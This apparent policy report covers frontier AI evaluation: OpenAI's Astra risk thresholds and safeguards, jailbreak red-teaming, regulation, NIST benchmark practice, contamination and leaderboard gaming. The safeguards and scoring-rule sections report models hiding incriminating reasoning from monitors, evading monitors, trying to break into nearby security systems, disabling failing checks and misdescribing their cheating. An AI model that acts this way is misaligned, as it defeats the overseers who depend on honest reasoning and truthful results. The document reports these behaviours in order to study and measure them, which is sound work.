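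The cyber decision depended more on expert judgement. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. Besides the browser attack described earlier, OpenAI's experts watched Astra go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI seems to have read its own definition cautiously, since two targets are not "many". That was probably right, because missing a real danger could have done far more harm than the some weeks of delay caused by a false alarm.

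The labels therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. "High" in biology meant that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out, while "Critical" in cyber meant that its experts had seen the model do something very close to what the definition describes.

Users also did not all get the same model. In one evaluation, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable, but 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

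### How strong are the safeguards?

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by Duan, Kara and colleagues, covers five practices for developers: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring use, controlling access, and testing before release. Testing doesn't block misuse by itself, but it informs the design of the other four.

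The simplest measure of refusal training is the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past that training) that the model resists. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. On high-risk biology, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat its older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra can't simply have learned to recognize that attacker's prompts.

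Even a high refusal rate may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so OpenAI also tested against attackers that adapt during a conversation, and counted the defence as successful only if it held against all of them. These tests covered the model alone, without the separate monitors that scan conversations in normal use and can block an answer.

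A useful test of the whole system measures how much effort a break-in takes. OpenAI assumes that any model probably has some "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, and tries to make them hard to find. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing, equal to running one standard AI chip for about 23 years. The attackers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which customers can't see. They found some new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

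Four private red-teaming firms also tried to jailbreak the model, with feedback about which layer had blocked them. They found no serious jailbreaks, defined as ones that unlocked forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI doesn't report how many days the firms had, so it is hard to know how reassuring this result is.

A model that refuses everything can look very safe, so testers also measure how often it allows harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra failed to refuse are less alarming if, as OpenAI believes, a would-be attacker needs tailored help at many stages and each stage is another chance to catch them.

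The safeguards also have to contain the model itself. OpenAI gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Astra was better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it was for earlier models.

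Test results of this kind soon go out of date because attackers share methods and learn from failure. Anthropic declines to guarantee its own protections against "continually adaptive attackers". A developer therefore has to repeat the tests for as long as people can use the model.

### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights defeats monitoring, access control and refusal training, just as theft of the weights does. Filtering the training data may remain more effective, because the user would have to supply the missing knowledge. For an open release, the developer should therefore compare the threshold with what the model can do after a determined effort to remove its refusals. For Astra, the relevant figure for exploit code would be closer to 92% than to 2.4%.

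The margin should also be wider, because outsiders will have years to improve their techniques. Google's framework allows lighter security for a model's weights if Google judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Google may also consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. Considering those models is reasonable for a single decision, but it has the same weakness as marginal risk, because the baseline rises with every release.

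### What an outsider needs to see

A reader can check a developer's reasoning only if the report contains enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological ability, and asks for:

1. **The threat:** which danger the test relates to, what results would rule the ability in or out, and an example question with an answer.
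2. **The test:** how many questions it has, of what type, who or what graded them, and how anyone checked the grading.
3. **Elicitation:** the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques used to get its best performance.
4. **The results:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. **The comparison:** who the human experts were, how the developer recruited them and how they scored, or why there were none.
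6. **The interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show those to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

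The standard measures how well a developer reports its tests, so a bad test can get full marks if it is reported well. Applying it would still have revealed the problem with Astra's tacit-knowledge score, which means little unless the reader knows that the model was refusing questions. OpenAI explained this, and gave question counts and expert baselines for its High biology tests. It disclosed less about how long its staff had to interpret the results and whether any of them disagreed. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separated the tests behind each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments", making it easier to see which results informed those decisions.

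### Assessors inside the company

A report covers only what the developer chose to examine. In August OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had tools. A tester using the model through an ordinary interface could not have discovered this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues at GovAI, argues that assessors working within a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices more deeply and flexibly.

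OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations that study AI models. They are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The pilot gives outside assessors more access, but that access depends on OpenAI's invitation.

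Anthropic has a narrower rule for outside review. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits information a safety researcher would need. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

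### Which steps are compulsory

No general US federal law requires developers to take any of these steps. The European Union and California do impose duties, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both sets of rules.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers can comply by signing and following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), or they can satisfy the Act in some other way. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

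| Step | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds | The Code requires levels of risk with a safety margin, including for weak elicitation | The developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, and follow it |
| Test the model | The Act requires evaluation, including adversarial testing; the Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time | The developer must assess catastrophic risk and publish a summary by the time of release |
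| Use outside evaluators | The Code normally requires them, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them |
| Decide on release | Under the Code, only if the developer finds the risk acceptable | By the developer's own framework |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

The EU and California both let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that judgement, whereas California mainly checks whether the company did what it promised.

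The White House chose voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On December 3, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they will presumably apply.

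### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that the tests go out of date quickly. In Astra's system card, OpenAI retired two biology tests and several cybersecurity tests, and was considering dropping two more. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A law that named particular tests and pass marks would probably be obsolete before anyone enforced it. Astra also shows that a voluntary framework can slow a company down even when this puts the company at some disadvantage.

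The company that wrote the threshold also ran the tests, judged the safeguards and stood to profit from the release, and it can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026 it has committed only to its own plans, and it offers the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that this broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, criticises that policy for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

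In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Google similarly writes that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all the relevant companies adopt them. If they are right, this is a strong argument for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic agrees, and thinks the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers' safety cases are adequate.

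It seems sensible for the law to require developers to test their models, publish the results, admit outside assessors and report incidents, but to leave the choice of tests to guidance that experts can revise. California already requires some of this, but it holds companies to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A legal minimum, such as a duty to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, would weaken that incentive.

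## How should a benchmark be chosen, run and scored?

AI 800-2 is the US government's fullest advice on benchmarks. The Center published the first draft on January 30, 2026. The document contains nine voluntary practices in three groups: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI models.

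The guidance covers automated benchmarks, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), these benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time. They are less suitable for subjective questions or tests that involve people, such as uplift studies.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a companion document, *Best Practice*, which builds on AI 800-2 but is written for outside evaluators and covers elicitation in more depth. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

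### Deciding what the test is for

Under AI 800-2, evaluators begin by writing down how they will use the result and which ability they want to measure. The same set of hacking challenges can serve different purposes, which need different settings and scores. A company that wants a model to check its code every day needs to know how well the model does on average. An agency worried about attackers needs to know the best result a patient person could get from many attempts, since one success may be enough.

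They also have to define the ability narrowly enough to test. A benchmark can measure "answering graduate-level science questions", but "scientific reasoning" is too vague. If an ability has several parts, the International Network recommends measuring them separately. For example, when a chemistry problem needs a lot of arithmetic, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed at the chemistry or the arithmetic.

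Next comes the choice of benchmark. Evaluators should record what each candidate measures and whether it tests the ability directly or only something related. The network suggests some further checks:

- Read some of the questions, instead of relying on the benchmark's name or description.
- Check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard. On the Center's three mathematics tests in July 2026, all five models scored at least 95%, which left little room to compare them.
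- Look for plenty of varied questions, so that one odd feature doesn't affect the whole score.
- Consider contamination, which is less likely if the questions or answers are private.
- Find out how well people do on the same questions, and whether enough people took the test for that figure to mean much.

The network also warned that the wish to automate marking can distort what evaluators measure. A program can easily mark a number or a letter, so evaluators may end up choosing questions with such answers.

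### Fixing the prompt, the tools and the budget

The protocol is the full set of procedures for the test, from the wording of the prompt to the method of scoring. Smith says a protocol should produce results that are comparable across models and relevant to real use, keep costs under control, and give models little chance to cheat.

Evaluators should always mark every model's answers by the same rules, but giving every model the same prompt can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may confuse another. The International Network therefore distinguishes between comparing models under identical conditions, which requires a fixed prompt, and finding out what each model can do at its best, which requires adjusting the prompt for each model.

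Evaluators have to make and record many other choices, including:

- **Reasoning effort.** Models can usually spend more computation before answering. This tends to raise both the score and the cost, especially in advanced mathematics.
- **Temperature**, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Even at a temperature of zero, the same question can produce different answers.
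- **Tools.** An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Internet access is a particularly important choice, because a model may find the answers online.
- **Budget.** An agent can keep trying for a long time, so evaluators need a limit on tokens, time or money, and a rule for when to stop.
- **Safeguards.** Evaluators should say whether these were on or off.
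- **Provider.** Companies that host the same open model may run it differently, for instance with its numbers rounded to save memory.

In one of CAISI's evaluations, the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on competition mathematics problems, it used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI reported that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, while the five models in the comparison were less than four points apart on each of the three tests. The prompt may have helped because the scoring program could locate the final answer more easily when it was labelled.

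Scores also depend on the token budget and scaffold. The Center's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and it thinks this is probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. So a reader can't safely compare the Center's figure for one model with a company's figure for another.

Sometimes an apparent effect is only noise. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI describes trying different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. An evaluator who tried all these settings and published only the 80% would have made the model look better, perhaps without finding a better way to use it.

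To avoid this, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators use the first, perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves. They use the second, typically 70–80% of the questions, to compare prompts and settings. They don't use the rest until they have finished tuning, and they report only the score on those questions. The network considers skipping this step one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

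### Running the test

The International Network advises starting with small runs to check that everything works, because finding a mistake on ten questions takes fewer resources than finding it on a thousand. Evaluators should keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider and settings, which are needed to work out later why two results differ.

Evaluators should also read a sample of the answers, particularly the failures. They may find that the model misinterpreted the instructions, refused without saying so, or gave a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejected. High scores can also be wrong. For example, a coding agent may remove the checks that its program fails, or find a solution left on the test computer. Some models also produce remarks that they seem to be in a test, and may behave differently because of it. Evaluators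 should report such remarks, although their absence doesn't prove that the model hasn't detected the test.

With an open model, poor results may come from a faulty installation. Reproducing one of the developer's published scores before running anything new is a useful check.

When answers are too long or varied for a simple program to mark, evaluators often use a second AI model as the judge, and should compare its marks with human marks on a sample. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes two problems with the group's own test of AI models that recommend houses. Auditors of the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The whole test would also break if the company behind the judge model withdrew it.

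### How far to trust a score

Suppose a model answers 80% of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly. Like the result of an uplift trial, this score depends partly on chance, because the test could have included different questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary with the choice of questions.

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the true success rate is *p*, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

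√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 198 ) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The 95% interval is about ±5.6 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. Setting aside three quarters of the test for tuning would leave about 50 questions for the final score and widen the margin to about 11 points. The network's rule of thumb therefore makes the final score on a small benchmark much less precise, and the network itself says the number of questions in each set matters more than the percentage.

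Comparing two models needs more care. Suppose a second model gets about 84% on the same test. If we treat the scores as two separate samples, the margin on the four-point difference is about ±7.6 points. But the models answered the same questions, so the comparison depends only on those where one was right and the other wrong. If the second model alone was right on 14 questions and the first alone on 6, the margin shrinks to about ±4.4 points, which is still larger than the four-point lead, so the lead could be luck.

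### What repeated runs can and cannot do

Asking a model each question several times reduces the error caused by variation in its answers to the same question, but not the error caused by which questions the benchmark happens to include.

Suppose inconsistency accounts for 0.06 of a total variance of 0.16, and differences between questions account for the other 0.10. Repeating the test ten times divides only the 0.06 by ten.

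| Runs per question | 95% margin for these 198 questions | 95% margin for all questions of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.4 points | ±5.6 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±4.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.4 points |

The two right-hand columns correspond to the distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

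Evaluators often publish one score without saying whether it measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The simple formula above gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy, but the margin is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say that one is better at questions of that kind. Most readers probably care about generalized accuracy, because few people need a model to answer those exact 198 questions.

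Generalized accuracy assumes that the questions resemble a random sample from some larger set, which is rarely quite true. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so it is hard to say what wider set of science questions it represents. More runs can't fix this problem, nor can they fix a wrong answer key, a bad prompt or contamination.

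The Center recommends in AI 800-2 that evaluators report uncertainty and limit their claims to what they tested. A careful claim would be that a model correctly answered 80% (±5.6 points) of a set of multiple-choice science questions, at a stated reasoning effort and without internet access. That result would not be enough to claim that the model reasons like a scientist.

### What a mixed model adds

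Keller and colleagues recommend a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly is given by

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the ability of the AI model and *d*ⱼ is the difficulty of the question. An AI model with an ability of 2 has a 95% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model, but treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve.

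The mixed model uses all the AI models' answers to estimate which questions are hard. It can therefore get more information from the same data than a simple average, which leaves out how other AI models did on each question.

NIST tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond covers science, BIG-Bench Hard has a variety of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the study, describes the main results:

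- For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave similar scores to simpler methods but narrower intervals.
- The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models.
- The difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. Either people and models struggle with different things, or the labels were poor to begin with.

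The study also found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about faulty logic, but that their results varied for different reasons. The penguin questions differed more in difficulty, with some much harder than others. On the logic task, models were more likely to change their answers when asked the same question again. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would therefore probably help more with the logic task.

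The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. For example, if a benchmark had many near-copies of a few questions, a statistical model that treated their difficulties as independent would give intervals that were too narrow. Evaluators can check some of the assumptions, which can also reveal faults in the benchmark. For a single AI model on a single test, the simple formula is usually enough.

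### Reliability

A model that is right 90% of the time can still be unreliable. If its tries are independent, it will be right five times in a row only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. A model that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10% has the same average, but it will succeed five times in a row on 90% of the tasks. A single run can't distinguish the two models, even though the second is much easier to work with because users can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

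Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) made this its main criticism. The researchers thought the Center had treated the number of tries mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, when repeated tries also measure something worth knowing in itself. They proposed that evaluators report four aspects of reliability beside accuracy:

1. **Consistency:** whether the model does the same thing each time under the same conditions.
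2. **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
3. **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
4. **Safety:** whether it stays within set limits, and how much harm its failures do.

Researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually giving each task five tries. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models often handled a broken connection well but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. The researchers called the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and models have improved considerably since 2025.

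They also found that mistakes in a benchmark distort these measurements more than accuracy scores. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. When the team removed tasks with known marking errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every model.

Whether an evaluation needs five tries depends on its purpose. If the goal is to estimate average ability, the table above suggests that extra money is usually better spent on more questions than on more tries. Repeated tries are worth the cost for an agent that will act without supervision, because one failure in ten might mean a wrong payment or a deleted database.

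### What else commenters wanted

The National Fair Housing Alliance, writing on behalf of 18 civil society groups, had tested whether several models steered homebuyers towards different areas based on race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. A well-run evaluation can miss the harm that matters most if nobody thought to test for it.

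The groups asked NIST to:

- make discrimination an explicit objective for tests of AI in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice;
- support new benchmarks for those areas, with results broken down by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics;
- combine benchmarks with human review, red-teaming and monitoring after release;
- explain what an organisation should do when a test finds harm.

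The first request fits automated testing quite well. An evaluator can send a model pairs of requests that are identical except for the customer's apparent race, and a program can compare the recommendations. But the groups wanted NIST to "require" several of these steps, which it can't do in a voluntary document. The Center had also focused AI 800-2 on capabilities, so meeting all the requests would make it much broader.

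The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praised the advice on agents' budgets and stopping rules, but found no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation. This matters because a company may update a model several times while its customers still rely on the first score. The group also wanted reports that insurers and other non-technical readers could understand.

### The Center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

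The Center has used many of these practices to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first evaluation in September 2025 and reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. An evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November.

In May 2026 CAISI published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model. It chose nine benchmarks in five domains. The table leaves out one of the three American models CAISI used for comparison.

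| Domain | Benchmark and task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive: capture-the-flag challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience: expert-level problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
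| Science | GPQA-Diamond: multiple-choice questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2: visual puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025: competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024: competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025: competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |

The Center ran V4 on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. The agents all used the same scaffold and had a budget of 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive and PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

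The Center then combined the results into one ability score, using a formula like the one for the mixed model above. V4 scored 800 (±28), against 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. The Center concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. Results on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months.

The table helps explain the disagreement. V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, and was only a point behind on GPQA-Diamond. It was far behind on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The Center gave each domain equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2 alone counted for as much as the three mathematics tests together. CTF-Archive also counted heavily, though the Center had estimated the score from only some of the challenges. The margin of ±28 doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, which is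 probably the largest source of uncertainty.

Critics objected to that list. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), some users of the forum Hacker News pointed to a thread that called the Center's work on DeepSeek a "hit piece" and complained about the choice of private benchmarks. Others posted results in which V4 matched the best models on advanced academic problems for much less money.

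The complaint is partly fair for PortBench. The Center wrote this test itself and keeps it private, which, as with DualChem, guards against contamination but prevents outside checks. Still, the Center says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. PortBench also can't account for the whole gap. CTF-Archive is public, and ARC-AGI-2 comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation.

Models given the same number of tokens can also cost different amounts to run. The Center found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with V4's cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Someone with a fixed sum to spend could give a cheaper model more attempts.

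The estimated lag has since changed with the models and the tests. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the best American model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to a South Korean news report, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

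## Why can a benchmark score mislead?

Longer tests and repeated runs reduce only the errors that come from chance, so a score can be very precise and still be wrong.

### Why the direction of the error matters

For a safety decision, a benchmark score that is too low is usually a worse mistake than one that is too high. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge. If a model should score 62% but the testers use a poor prompt and measure 57%, the developer releases it without the safeguards. If a second model should score 55% but scores 65% because some of the questions were in its training data, it gets safeguards it doesn't need, which cost money and annoy users.

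A company choosing between two products cares mostly about the difference between them. A weak prompt that lowers both models' scores by five points doesn't change their ranking, but leaked questions that raise one model's score by ten points can lead the company to buy the worse one.

High scores also help developers sell products, while low scores on dangerous abilities make it easier for them to release a model. So it seems reasonable to suspect that advertised scores are too high and scores for dangerous abilities are too low. Tests of safeguards are an exception, because a high score on them is reassuring.

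### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out, which inflates its score. Developers try to filter out the copies, usually by looking for training text that shares a long run of words or characters with a test question, but this method misses reworded copies.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded copies of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the first stage of training and all of the text from later stages. A program picked the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and an AI model judged whether learning to solve the problem in the passage would be enough to solve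 the question. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from the competition site CodeForces. Together, the standard filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of those for MBPP.

After Olmo 3 was trained on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half. It rose by about as much on the other half, whose questions the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those, so they are a weak comparison. When such duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate in Olmo's real data, the gain on the unseen MuSR questions was still 10–11 points.

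The 10–11 points measured on MuSR don't show how much contamination has inflated any published score. The researchers found plenty of natural duplicates for the programming tests but none for MuSR. On MBPP, training on reworded copies added 7 points on unseen problems and only 2 on seen ones.

The result weakens a popular check. In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked benchmark builders to keep some questions private and measure the difference between public and private scores. A large gap suggests that a model has memorised the public questions. But if training on copies of the public questions improves scores on the private ones just as much, there will be no gap, and the check won't detect that training.

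A private test of a different kind avoids this problem but is harder to interpret. In CAISI's July 2026 results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by about 36 on PortBench, which is private. Contamination may explain part of the difference between these gaps, but PortBench also tests a different task, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at it.

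Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test, even if none were in their training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with six sets of medical questions. Their main test agent, Tongyi Deep Research, came across a page with both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set taken from medical exams. It got more than 95% of those right, compared with 87% on the whole set. The researchers estimated that leaks raised overall scores by at most 4%. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but it would also remove a research agent's main tool.

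### Exploiting the scoring rule

A scoring program can only check for visible signs that a model has done the task. For a software repair, it usually checks whether the repaired program passes a set of tests. Models sometimes pass these checks without doing the task, which also makes their scores too high.

When NIST reviewed records of its own tests in 2025, it found several cases where a model passed without doing the intended task. OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made one of a program's internal checks fail, but it switched off the check instead. GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular flaw to make a server hang, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. Successful tricks like these were rare on most of the benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that wouldn't have solved the real problem, and the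 other four models passed none that way. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried at least once to guess the answer to a hacking challenge, and none ever guessed right.

Newer models still do this. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK AI Security Institute found rule-breaking in 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's runs on cyber tasks and 14.1% of GPT-5.4's, with three other models in between. More capable models did not break the rules more often, and the institute thinks how developers train a model matters as well as its ability. These percentages include attempts that may have gained the model nothing, so the effect on scores is probably smaller.

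Asking a model whether it cheated does not help much. When the institute tried this, models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Reading the records works better. NIST has three AI reviewers score each record and combines their scores, then people confirm the cases in which the cheating worked. Evaluators can close known loopholes, as the developers of CVE-Bench did after models found ways to succeed without exploiting the intended flaws.

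Some of these successes still matter for a safety decision. Flooding a server is a real attack, although cruder than the one the test was meant to measure. An evaluator who only corrects the score may lose useful information about what the model can do.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, so a larger lead means a higher chance of winning the next vote.

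*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 10 points (the standard error). The highest of the 27 will be about 1220 on average, so publishing only that score would overstate the model's ability by about 20 points.

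Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That was right, but a company exploits the same noise when it picks its highest score.

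The operators had a better argument about the size of the effect. They said the paper's simulation, which suggested much larger gains, used an arbitrary figure for how much the versions vary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. This is plausible because, with a standard error of 5 points, the best of 50 identical copies would score about 11 points too high.

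A company that tries many versions of a model also learns what Arena's voters like, and can choose or train a model to suit them. New votes don't remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

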